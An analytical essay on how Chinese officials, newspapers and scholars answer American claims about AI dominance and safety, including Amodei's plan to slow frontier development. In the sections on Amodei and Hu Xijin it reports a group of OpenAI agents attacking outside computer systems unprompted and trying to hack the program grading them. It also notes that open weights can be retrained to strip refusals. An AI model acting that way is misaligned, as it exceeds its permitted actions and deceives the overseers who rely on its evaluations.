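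In the summer of 2026, Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee of the US House of Representatives, told a think-tank audience that America was the "superhero" of global AI and China the "supervillain". Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the biggest AI risk to America was a Chinese lead, rather than safety or unemployment. On 8 July, *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, printed a reply by Hu Dingkun (2026) titled *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* ("Who is the supervillain of global AI?"). Hu accused American politicians of demonising Chinese AI to justify holding it back, and wrote that the United States should stop calling itself the superhero while acting as the supervillain.

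Hu Dingkun starts with open-weight models, which Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Meituan have released in quick succession despite American chip controls. He cites an American magazine's report that African developers use Chinese models to build systems in local languages. Chinese models handle more than 60 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. He says China has never barred any country from its models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic block Chinese users.

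Hu Dingkun then lists American limits on access. On 12 June the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models and temporarily barred all foreign institutions and nationals from using them. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted. Hu thinks "safety" is a pretext for giving Americans first use of the best tools.

His last accusation concerns the military use of American AI. He cites a *Financial Times* report that the National Security Agency was working with Anthropic to use the company's Mythos model in cyberattacks, and American reports that US forces used a version of xAI's Grok in lethal operations that struck 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

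The military charge bears most directly on safety and would probably trouble a reader from a third country most. But Hu Dingkun does not say what the Chinese military does with AI, so the charge supports only version 1, that American dominance is dangerous. The limits on access are more ambiguous. A government that thinks a model could help hackers has a good reason to hold it back, and supporters of the democratic-lead argument would call that caution. But barring all foreigners, including allies, while Americans keep their access seems to fit Hu Dingkun's explanation better. His complaint about Chinese users is weaker, because the Chinese government also blocks ChatGPT.

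He writes that Chinese AI has never threatened any country and that China is a leader of global AI governance. Both claims are part of version 3, though he never calls China the superhero. He cites the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative as evidence of China's leadership, and ends by urging the two countries to govern AI together, which is closer to version 2.

### People's Daily Online in June

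People's Daily Online, the website of the party's main newspaper, had published two long articles on the same theme in June. One of them, *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), is purely an attack. It retells the journalist Taylor Lorenz's report that Build American AI, a group linked to a political fund with money from the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and other technology investors, offered influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video to warn against Chinese AI. In one sample script, the speaker worries that China will get her children's data and take American jobs. If Lorenz is right, some American alarm about Chinese AI is paid for, though it could still be justified. The sample script does not mention war or loss of control.

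On 25 June People's Daily Online (2026) published a more ambitious article, based on interviews with Chinese scholars. It dismisses the "China AI threat" as "old wine in a new bottle", then makes a positive case for China with examples such as a translation system that helped earthquake relief in Myanmar and a disaster-warning system that China gave to Djibouti and Mongolia. Zhang Linghan, of the China University of Political Science and Law, argues that developing countries want both the benefits of AI and effective control of its risks, and that China offers them an alternative to the European and American models.

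Zhang's remark is close to version 3, because she credits a Chinese approach with managing risk. But the article doesn't explain how Chinese rules would control a dangerous model better than European or American ones, and its examples show only that Chinese AI is useful. Another of the scholars, Chen Qi of Tsinghua University, makes the unusual concession that differences in political systems make concerns between the two countries understandable. The Initiative, by contrast, says that a country's social system should not affect its right to AI. The article concludes that China and the United States share responsibility for AI, so it too ends with version 2.

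### Amodei's plan for a slower frontier

The September exchange began on the 12th with an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI was speeding up the building of its own successors and because a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent the time on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend.

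His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access, and Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

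Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, a critical essay, that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies were ten months ahead, for example, they could spend at most ten months on testing before a Chinese project passed them. Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He wrote that the Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if the projects avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

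On this reasoning, holding China back is a safety measure. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated his third step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

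The phrase "carefully preventing" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the September essay, in which Amodei says that less severe incidents of the same kind as OpenAI's have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A Chinese reader could fairly say that he makes an exception for his own side, since he concludes from American accidents that companies should be more careful, but from imagined Chinese accidents that China must not lead. His best defence is that outside evaluators will be able to check what American companies do, but this depends on whether the companies let them in and whether Chinese companies would do the same.

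### The replies from Beijing

The *Global Times* replied the next day with a commentary that other Chinese outlets also carried, including Beijing Daily under the title *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Aiming at Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script"). The commentary accepts that loss of control is a real danger shared by all of humanity. But it says that Amodei wants to cut off China's supplies first and negotiate a joint slowdown afterwards, and that the real purpose is to protect an American monopoly. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes the newspaper as saying that Amodei's true agenda is "to attempt to curb China's AI development".

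The commentary also accuses him of trying to keep China out of global AI governance. This is unfair, because he says in the essay that "global pacing will require cooperation with China" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He wants China to take part in the talks, but on terms that keep it behind in AI.

The commentary's author claims that cutting China out would sharply increase the risk of loss of control, and that a slowdown without China would be meaningless because it is one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI. The author does not explain how the extra risk would arise. Perhaps researchers in the two countries would share fewer warnings and fixes, which is plausible. Or Chinese developers outside the agreement might keep building systems they could not control, but saying so would concede Amodei's point about Chinese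 projects. Neither explanation implies that Chinese AI is safer than American AI, so the commentary supports only versions 1 and 2.

Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry responded on 14 September. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he condemned fear-mongering and said all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI. He did not say whether anyone should slow down, and he did not claim that China was safer. Like Mao Ning in June, he kept to version 2 and avoided the harsher language used in newspapers.

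The technology commentator Xiang Ligang calls Amodei's position contradictory in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a *Global Times* report republished on the party newspaper's site, People's Daily Online. Amodei says slowing AI worldwide requires cooperation with China, yet he wants to restrict China's access to chips and widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institution, raises the same problem more mildly in the ABC News story. She says Beijing will ask what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricts China's access to computing power.

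Governments often use pressure to bring about negotiations, so the two are not always contradictory. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) recommends that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle trade to secure a mutual slowdown, but he also says that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Xiang's criticism therefore applies less to the chip controls than to what Amodei would offer in return for a Chinese slowdown. Amodei calls the next three to five years the period when AI matters most geopolitically, so a promise of equality afterwards may have little appeal in Beijing.

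In Chen's *Global Times* report of 14 September, Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, made the more damaging argument that worry about China was crowding out safety and long-term risks in American policy. Recent statements by American politicians supported this. Asked the day before about slowing down, President Trump had said that the United States was leading China and that whoever won AI would win. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety. Amodei needs the American government to give up some of its lead to be more cautious, but these politicians were treating the lead as a reason not to. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst quoted in the same report, says that China develops and governs the technology in parallel. He is claiming that China is careful, but he gives no example of a rule that has made a model safer.

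### A brain without a body

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times* and one of China's best-known nationalist commentators, made the argument closest to version 3 in the September exchange. In an essay published on the Phoenix news site on 13 September, he compares American AI to an enormous brain on a feeble body. He says American companies have spent vast sums training ever cleverer models, while electricity, manufacturing and practical uses have not kept up. He likens such an AI to a narcissist who never leaves the house. It is expensive and clever, he argues, but gets into trouble because it has nothing to do.

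He describes Chinese AI as growing a brain and a body together. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025 and expects more than 900 million in 2026. It also has abundant electricity and the world's largest manufacturing sector, and its banks, factories, power grids and hospitals already use AI. He says what matters is who can integrate AI into society, and he denies that the first to reach artificial general intelligence will gain everything.

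Unlike most of these writers, Hu Xijin compares the two countries on safety and attributes the difference to balanced growth. He does not quite make the version 3 argument, because he never says that other countries would be safer if China led. In much of the essay, he predicts that China will win.

Hu Xijin also misreports Amodei. He writes that "to pace" does not mean to slow down, and that one of its meanings is that America sets the speed and others follow. Hu is right that the plan is meant to keep America ahead, but Amodei wrote in bold type that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Hu also says Amodei wrote the essay because American AI is becoming more self-aware, which is not one of the two reasons Amodei gives for changing his mind.

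The idea that idle AI makes trouble does not fit the incident that alarmed both men. According to Amodei, the OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading their performance. They had work to do, and some of the danger came from how they tried to get a good grade for it. Giving such agents more work in power grids and hospitals would also give them more ways to cause harm.

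A better argument for practical AI is that a company selling a model to read X-rays or schedule trains can measure the model's mistakes, and customers will complain about them. The company also has less reason to build a system that improves itself, one of the two developments that worried Amodei. *美国为什么想封禁中国开源AI* (2026) ("Why America wants to ban Chinese open-source AI"), from the Shanghai nationalist news site Guancha, similarly contrasts a Chinese view of AI as a tool for every industry with what it calls Silicon Valley's almost religious worship of the technology. If China really were keeping to modest tools and the United States were not, that would be some evidence that China's course was less likely to end in loss of control.

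This contrast is overstated. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, and DeepSeek has long described general intelligence as its goal. American companies also sell AI to hospitals and factories. Hu Xijin himself says that Chinese companies have matched the performance of American models with fewer chips. If so, the Chinese brain is as capable as the American one, and a stronger body will not necessarily control it.

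### Whether openness makes AI safer

Chinese writers most often point to open-weight models. Hu Dingkun treats them as proof that China shares its AI while America hoards its own. The Guancha essay turns this contrast into an argument about safety. It grants that worries about cyberattacks, biological weapons and superintelligence are not groundless, but asks why, if AI is really that dangerous, Americans mostly want to restrict their competitors, and who decides which countries may use it.

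They answer with an analogy to nuclear technology. They say the great powers guarded nuclear weapons during the Cold War but exported nuclear energy, and that America now treats AI as a weapon while China treats it as infrastructure to share. The comparison helps their case less than they suppose, because nuclear exports meant for peaceful use also contributed to a weapons test. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States. Suppliers tightened their export rules in response. A model that helps programmers find flaws in software can likewise help criminals find them, and a developer cannot take back the weights after publishing them.

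Whether openness is evidence of safety depends on the danger. It protects well against monopoly and coercion. A government that has downloaded a model can keep running it after a quarrel with Beijing or Washington, but nobody can promise it continued access to a service on an American company's computers. For a ministry in Kenya or Indonesia, that may well be the most pressing kind of safety, and the June controls on Anthropic's models showed that the worry about losing access was reasonable.

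For misuse, the effect is closer to the reverse. Anyone who has the weights can retrain a model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the developer can't monitor for criminal users or cut them off. Guancha points out that attackers quickly find ways around the safeguards on closed models too. That narrows the difference, but the owner of a closed model can at least fix a flaw once someone finds it.

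Openness is weak evidence either way about the risk of losing control of AI. Independent researchers can examine an open model more closely than a closed one, and they may find faults that its developer missed. But once an open model is released, nobody can recall every copy if it turns out to behave badly. None of these Chinese writers cites a study of whether open release has made AI safer on balance.

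Openness is also poor evidence of good intentions, because a selfish company would have much the same reasons to choose it. Chinese developers started behind and had fewer chips to serve customers directly, so free models were a good way to win users. Guancha itself explains that the companies give up some immediate revenue to gain an ecosystem, meaning the developers and businesses that build on their models. Meta, an American company, released its Llama models openly for similar reasons. Chinese writers who attribute American secrecy to greed and Chinese openness to generosity are repeating the mistake that Bronfenbrenner's schoolchildren made about Russian trees.

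A Chinese company would give outsiders more convincing evidence that it put safety ahead of market share if it withheld a model as too dangerous to publish. But Hu Dingkun condemns American companies for doing the same.

### The charge of self-interest

Almost every Chinese reply to Amodei accuses him of promoting his own company's interests. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) had already made this accusation in June about a policy paper that Anthropic released in May. In September Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, told the *Global Times* that Anthropic faced growing competition from cheap Chinese open models and wanted to protect its advantage. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, made a subtler version of the argument in the report that People's Daily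 Online carried. He said that once people believe AI will decide the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business, which raises its valuation and the barriers to competitors.

Many Americans make similar charges. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but he notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. American critics don't need to please Chinese censors, so the charge is more than propaganda.

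The charge of self-interest fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others, and an interested party can still be right. Chip controls and a ban on copying the abilities of American models would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors while doing little harm to Anthropic. Outside evaluators and a speed limit would restrict Anthropic too. A leading company might accept a speed limit to keep its lead, so accepting one doesn't clearly prove sincerity. But a purely selfish company would be unlikely to start by letting outsiders inspect its work, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not its competitors followed.

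Guancha goes further and accuses the American AI safety movement of double standards. It says the movement's members call for a pause on open models while staying silent about the rapid progress of closed ones. Its main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, but the accusation is wrong about him. In *Time* in 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest models, with no exception for American companies or armed forces. The accusation is stronger against people who believe AI might kill everyone and still want America to build it first.

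A second Guancha article, *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026) ("'China must not catch up': America's AI giants grow more hawkish"), summarises a report in *The Guardian* that the industry's fear of China has selfish economic motives but also reflects hawkish beliefs that run deep in the technology world. Guancha adds that China's own understanding of AI has always been "rational and pragmatic", a direct claim that China is the more sensible power. The article examines the motives of a series of American executives but does not cover those of Chinese companies or officials, who also have interests at stake. Chinese developers would gain customers if Washington dropped its warnings about their models, and would gain access to chips if it dropped its controls. Their government wants both changes.

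## Chinese scholarship on American and Chinese AI power

Chinese scholars have more space than officials and columnists to explain why they distrust American AI, and they often write for one another rather than for foreigners. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng reviewed 140 Chinese articles on military AI, totalling more than 800,000 characters, for *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025). The sample included every article published between 1988 and 2022 in CNKI, China's largest academic database, with both 智能 ("intelligent") and 军事 ("military") in its title. Their authors were mainly military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Zeng also used software to count the most common words and the words that appeared next to "USA".

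### A rival and a model

Ninety of the articles, or 64 percent, mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. Zeng thinks the writers see it as a rival whose successes cause anxiety, a benchmark for China's progress and a model to imitate. He does not count the articles that express each view, so his study does not show whether fear or admiration is more common. His word counts measure only attention, so an engineer describing an American drone and an officer warning about it would both add to the total.

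American announcements seem to have prompted much of this writing. The earliest article, from 1988, described American software for military decisions and said China should feel some urgency, but few others followed until 2015. In late 2014 the Pentagon had announced its Third Offset strategy, a plan to keep its military advantage through new technology, including AI. Then in 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The most cited article in the sample explains how AlphaGo worked and what it might mean for command in war. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, warned elsewhere that a country that fell behind in military AI might never recover, because "war may not give you time to catch up".

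Hu Xiaofeng feared that China would be weak. Wang Li, of a state-owned defence electronics company, similarly argued for haste because backward countries come under the control of others. China justified its first atomic bomb in much the same way. This argument does not depend on China being a safer owner of military AI, and Zeng quotes nobody who says it would be.

The authors thought that China was well behind. Some placed it behind the United States, Israel and Russia in practical military uses of AI. Meanwhile, many Americans were saying that China was winning the AI race or had already won it. People who build weapons have a motive for such pessimism, since reporting that China was comfortably ahead would weaken their case for funding.

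The articles contain little about safety. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that hasty adoption of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the armed forces. Zeng found that most of the other authors wanted urgent action, and some who admitted that AI was unreliable still thought every army would have to use it. Even Li and Du worried mainly that AI would make the Chinese military less effective, not that people would lose control of it.

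Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) identify three ethical principles in the Chinese official, military and academic texts they surveyed for *China and the Ethics of Military AI*. The principles are that each state should set its own ethical rules, that humans should control AI under the leadership of the Communist Party, and that some ambiguity is useful because it leaves room for both international cooperation and national security. The second principle limits how much China's promises of human control can reassure other countries, because Party control might stop a machine from starting a war by mistake but would not prevent a war that the Party chose to start.

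Zeng's sample leaves out classified work and any article on drone swarms or autonomous weapons that did not have both of his search terms in its title. He cautions that the articles do not give the military's official position. Outsiders still depend on such articles because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has not published official guidance on how it would fight with AI, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

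The sample also stops in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes how the chatbot's success made China more anxious about the technological gap and raised fears for the regime's security. Beijing responded with rules on generative AI to preserve stability at home. The American think tank RAND (2026) examined more recent military thinking by collecting more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025. It describes AI as central to the PLA's aim of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century, so the PLA may not stop once it has caught up.

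### How Chinese experts explain American policy

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai describes American policy in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Guancha. She says the first Trump administration mostly restricted particular companies, such as Huawei. The Biden administration tried to control everything that determines how strong a frontier model can be, from chip design and manufacturing to memory and software. The second Trump administration also wants other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards. All three treated China as America's main competitor in AI.

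Most people in Washington would accept this account. Cai also distinguishes between groups of Americans, unlike the Cold War hard-liners who saw the other side's leadership as a single bloc. Nvidia wants to keep selling chips to China, while Anthropic supports strict controls. Republicans fear that early regulation would let China take the lead. Democrats fear that unregulated AI would cause a public backlash and damage American competitiveness in the long run. Cai says that they agree on competing with China but disagree about how to do it and how much to sacrifice.

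She is harsher in an article that Tracking People's Daily presents in translation as *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*. She defines digital hegemony as a few countries using their advantages in technology, platforms, data and rules to dominate the global order, and names the United States as the main example. This is version 1, that American dominance is dangerous. The remedy she proposes to Guancha is version 2, that no single country should dominate. She wants China to be one of several suppliers for countries such as France and Japan, and says that dependence on China should not replace dependence on America. She also admits that Chinese models trail the best American ones, so she is not asking China to give up a lead.

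Cai and Wang Yibo argue in *From Technology to Power* (2026) that the logic of power now dominates American AI strategy. They think AI has become part of national power and an expression of Donald Trump's personal authority. If they are right about Trump's role, some of the danger might pass when he leaves office, and a temporary danger is a weak reason for a permanent Chinese bid to lead. Cai and Wang also cite Chinese research that found American strategy becoming more confrontational and less focused on governance.

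Other experts make fewer distinctions. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, told the *Global Times* in September 2026 that both American technology companies and politicians see AI as the key to preserving American hegemony. In the same report, Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, explained this attitude by saying that Americans expect other countries to treat them as they would treat others, and so assume that anyone who gets ahead will push them down. Sputnik reprinted the report under the title *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026).

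Zhou is accusing Americans of projecting their own motives onto China, which intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging. This may be partly true, but it would make American fears mistaken only if China would behave better with a lead, and Zhou gives no evidence that it would. Americans can also base their fear of Chinese AI on the Party's use of surveillance in Xinjiang, which requires no projection.

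Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing made a blunter accusation in August, in an interview with Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of the *Global Times*. A former Pentagon official had written in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese AI could threaten American infrastructure. Wang likened this to a thief crying "stop thief", because American forces had used AI in the war with Iran. Yet in the same interview, *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”* (2026) ("Former US defence official hypes the 'China AI threat'"), he said that China should face the security risks of open-source models and limit those risks through rules and cooperation. His admission weakens the common claim in Chinese newspapers that open models show China is the more responsible power.

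Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks Trump wants a reputation as a peace president and might therefore extend the understanding Xi and Biden reached in 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons. This motive could be useful to China. Sun's essay appears in a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy.

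Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with ties to China's security ministry, wrote on the website China-US Focus in December 2025 that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, had succeeded for specific reasons. The White House had just compared the project to its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. If AI lacks the conditions that made the bomb project work, a crash programme may not give any country a decisive lead. Version 4, the argument that China must get ahead first for safety's sake, would then lose one of its premises.

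### Scholars who want China to win

Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University who often talks with officials, says openly that China should win the AI competition. In a September 2025 essay, translated as *China's AI Strategy*, he compares American developers to Daoists in search of immortality. He says they expect a general model to reach sudden enlightenment, the "singularity", and become godlike. In his view, Americans fear that China will reach the singularity first and hope to defeat China by reaching it themselves. He compares Chinese AI to an old craftsman who keeps improving his skills in mines, ports and hospitals.

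Di suspects that the singularity will never arrive, so he has no reason to race towards it for safety's sake and does not hold version 4. That bet looks riskier than it did when he made it, since Amodei wrote a year later that AI was already speeding up the building of its successors. Di wants China to win the market, and he expects victory to go to the country whose AI gathers data and revenue from the more than six billion people outside China and the United States. He therefore recommends a "land-grabbing" mentality and argues that China should use subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to spread its AI abroad, even at a loss. His list of exports includes self-driving cars, surgical systems and military operational systems.

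Di worries about what AI will do to people. He predicts that humanity will divide into those who control AI, who will be healthy and long-lived, and those under its control, who will be poor and sick and live in an illusion designed for them. He also expects that most people will have no work and that governments will give the most to whoever causes the most trouble. But he expects these pressures in China as well as America, and does not argue that a Chinese victory would relieve them. So he does not hold version 3, that Chinese leadership makes AI safer or the world more stable.

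Di clearly exempts China from the criticism he makes of the United States. He accuses American companies of monopolistic ambitions but describes Chinese open models as a free ride for the rest of the world. A small country under diplomatic pressure to put Chinese systems into its army might consider that pressure hegemonic. Rebecca Arcesati, who introduces the translation, notes that Di seems less concerned about Xi's own "no less messianic" belief that AI can solve China's problems.

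In *China's AI Gambit*, Liu Shaoshan, the Shenzhen researcher who once worked with Amodei, also presents a plan for Chinese dominance. He bases it on the spread of TCP/IP, the American-designed rules that computers use to exchange data over the internet. He believes that the internet gave the United States a worldwide means of controlling discourse, and that China can gain comparable influence by exporting open models and the standards that come with them. An American could correctly cite Di and Liu as proof that influential Chinese want to lead the world in AI, but the two want this for power and money, and neither says that it would make AI safer.

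### Lu Chuanying and Huang Ping

Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, compares the two countries on safety. In his essay in the Tsinghua collection, he calls the American approach "model-centric" because a few companies concentrate money and computing power on improving the strongest models. He says this brings quick breakthroughs but could lock the country into a single technical path, and that concentrating computing power and data makes ethical and security problems worse. He describes China as taking a "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which the state coordinates the spread of AI through industry and government and leaves room for several technical approaches. Lu writes that the Chinese path has advantages in "stability and controllability", although it is harder to coordinate and makes the timing of breakthroughs harder to predict.

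Lu comes very close to version 3, because he compares the countries and names a feature of China that could explain the difference. But he denies that there is a "simplistic hierarchy" between the two paths, and does not suggest that other countries would be safer if China led. He may have held back out of politeness, since the Tsinghua centre published the collection in English and has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with Brookings.

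Keeping several approaches open protects a country from relying entirely on one that fails, but it doesn't make any particular powerful model easier to control. A state that has built AI into its factories and ministries may also find it harder to switch the AI off. Lu supports his contrast by saying that Chinese strategy documents do not use the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI). But in April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

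Huang Ping, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, sees the contest as one between value systems. In a September 2025 essay, which Sinification translated as *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he accuses Washington of seeking unquestioned dominance and wanting to turn AI into a new "colonial" tool. He asks whether the world will get the "hegemonic way" (霸道, *badao*), in which might makes right, or the "kingly way" (王道, *wangdao*) of inclusive and shared rule. He implies that the United States represents the first and China the second.

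Huang says China's goal should be "not losing". He thinks it should keep pace in the technologies it needs most, without trying to match the United States everywhere or to crush it. He warns against technological nationalism and denies that China wants to use AI to rebuild the global economic order. Huang believes something like version 3 about Chinese values, but his advice fits version 2. The two are compatible if parity is enough to prevent American domination. His advice is harder to reconcile with his statement that the winner may determine the world's "underlying operational logic", because parity would leave that undecided.

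Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin of Fudan stay closer to version 2 in a 2026 journal article, *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对* ("The rise of 'sovereign AI' in the global South and China's cooperative response"). They discuss Brazil and Indonesia, which want AI under national control, and argue that such efforts can prevent a monopoly over technical standards and rules. China would contribute open models that countries can run on their own computers. But a country that needed Chinese engineers for every repair would not gain much sovereignty. Zhang and Chen also expect this cooperation to give China and its partners more say in governance.

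### Why Chinese power is supposed to be different

Huang's "kingly way" is an old idea, and so is the belief that a strong China would not act like other strong countries. The promise never to seek hegemony goes back at least to Mao Zedong, who in 1972 told the country to dig tunnels deep, store grain everywhere and never seek hegemony. China's 1978 constitution included a promise never to seek hegemony or become a superpower. Mao had adapted his slogan from fourteenth-century advice to the rebel Zhu Yuanzhang to build high walls, store plenty of grain and be slow to call himself king. Zhu waited, and then founded the Ming dynasty. A suspicious American could note that the original advice was only to delay claiming the throne, but Mao replaced that part with a call never to seek hegemony.

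In ancient Chinese philosophy, 霸 (hegemony) was not always a term of blame. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, China's best-known theorist of international relations, discusses its older meaning in *Ancient Chinese Thought, Modern Chinese Power* (2011), drawing on the third-century BC philosopher Xunzi. Xunzi ranked three kinds of power among states. The best was humane authority (王), which attracted followers by moral example. Hegemony came second, since a hegemon relied on strength but kept its promises to its allies. The worst was tyranny (强), which relied on force and trickery.

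In Yan's own theory, moral realism, states compete for power, but the quality of their leadership, including its morality, helps determine which of them rise. In a *New York Times* essay that same year, he wrote that China would have to win more high-quality friends than America, and that humane authority begins with a society at home that people abroad admire. This would support version 3 only if China had earned other countries' trust through its conduct, and the United States could meet that condition first.

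Feng Zhang examined the belief in China's special goodness in "The Rise of Chinese Exceptionalism in International Relations" (2013) and identified three claims: that China is a great power that wants to reform international politics, that it is peaceful and benevolent, and that it seeks harmony among different peoples. Zhang concluded that believers mix facts with myths by drawing selectively on a very long history. Wang Yiwei gave a recent example when he answered the American official with a classical saying that all things grow together without harming one another, and added that some Americans would not understand it. Di offers a cruder version, attributing Chinese pragmatism to a bone-deep disbelief in gods and Chinese algorithms to an inborn ethnic talent for mathematics.

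In *Cultural Realism* (1995), the American political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston tested the idea of a peaceful Chinese tradition by comparing classical military texts with what Ming officials wrote to the throne about fighting the Mongols. The officials knew the Confucian language of virtue and restraint, but mostly reasoned as if conflict were normal and force worked. The Ming also tended to attack more when they were stronger. If that pattern still held, China's restraint while it was behind in AI would be a poor guide to what it would do with a lead.

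Johnston also studied the People's Republic, and found in a 1998 article that between 1949 and 1992 it entered militarised disputes more often than most major powers, though less often than the United States. It often used a high level of force, especially over territory. China took islands from South Vietnam in January 1974, three months before Deng Xiaoping told the United Nations that it would not become a bullying superpower, and it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Beijing calls the 1979 war a counterattack in self-defence, but a government that counts every use of force as defence can always say it has kept its promise never to seek hegemony.

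David Kang gives historical evidence on the other side in *East Asia Before the West* (2010). He counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841, when China was usually by far the strongest. But his count leaves out China's many wars with the peoples of the steppe, on which much of Johnston's case rests. China seems to have been gentler towards neighbours that accepted its superior rank, so a country that rejected Chinese leadership in AI would have little reason to expect the same treatment.

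Exceptionalism may do the most harm by making a rival's fear hard to understand. In a 2018 essay, Johnston argued that it makes Chinese people less able to see how their country's actions can set off a security dilemma. Someone sure that China is peaceful by nature will conclude that countries arming against it must be hostile. Americans who believe that a democratic lead in AI threatens nobody can make the same mistake.

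### Distrust on both sides

Several Chinese scholars say that the distrust is mutual. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, describes a "trust deficit" in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026). She writes that Americans increasingly see Chinese AI as a challenge from a rival political system, while people in China see American rules and alliances as a way to contain their country. She says both sides already understand many of the risks, but each first asks whether a joint project would benefit the other side more. She cites John Herz's security dilemma and argues that ending all cooperation would make neither country safer.

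In a second essay, *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao calls the idea of a race "deeply misleading". AI still depends on research, talent and supply chains that cross borders. Racing rewards speed over safety, and it encourages each government to see even the other's precautions as hostile. Xiao is especially worried about accidents, because a government that distrusts its rival might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack. This argument applies to Chinese racing as much as American racing, so it contradicts version 4.

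Xiao mainly blames American policy for the change from scientific exchange to rivalry between the two countries, and in the Tsinghua collection she calls for a "shift in mindset" only in Washington. Though she has criticized Anthropic in the *Global Times*, much of her work is about risks that the two countries share.

Qi Haotian of Peking University goes further in his essay for Xiao and colleagues. He warns that the two countries could "win the race but lose security", since each treats the other's new weapons as pressure to build more. He thinks "security dilemma" is too mild a term for this, because both countries hope to use AI to change the military balance in their own favour rather than merely preserve the status quo. Chinese officials describe their military policy as defensive, so Qi's admission that China also seeks an advantage is more credible because it is inconvenient for his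 own side.

He also rejects a simple choice between competition and cooperation. In a 2025 journal article, *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), Qi sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do and how easily people can identify the danger. Military systems and critical infrastructure carry high risks, and most commercial uses carry lower ones. Technical faults are usually easier to identify than slow, indirect effects. He uses these two measures to derive four kinds of relationship between countries: regulation and control, joint development, adversarial racing and cautious separation. The United States and China could therefore race in one field while working together in another. He adds that they may disagree about how risky a technology is, which makes one keener than the other to cooperate.

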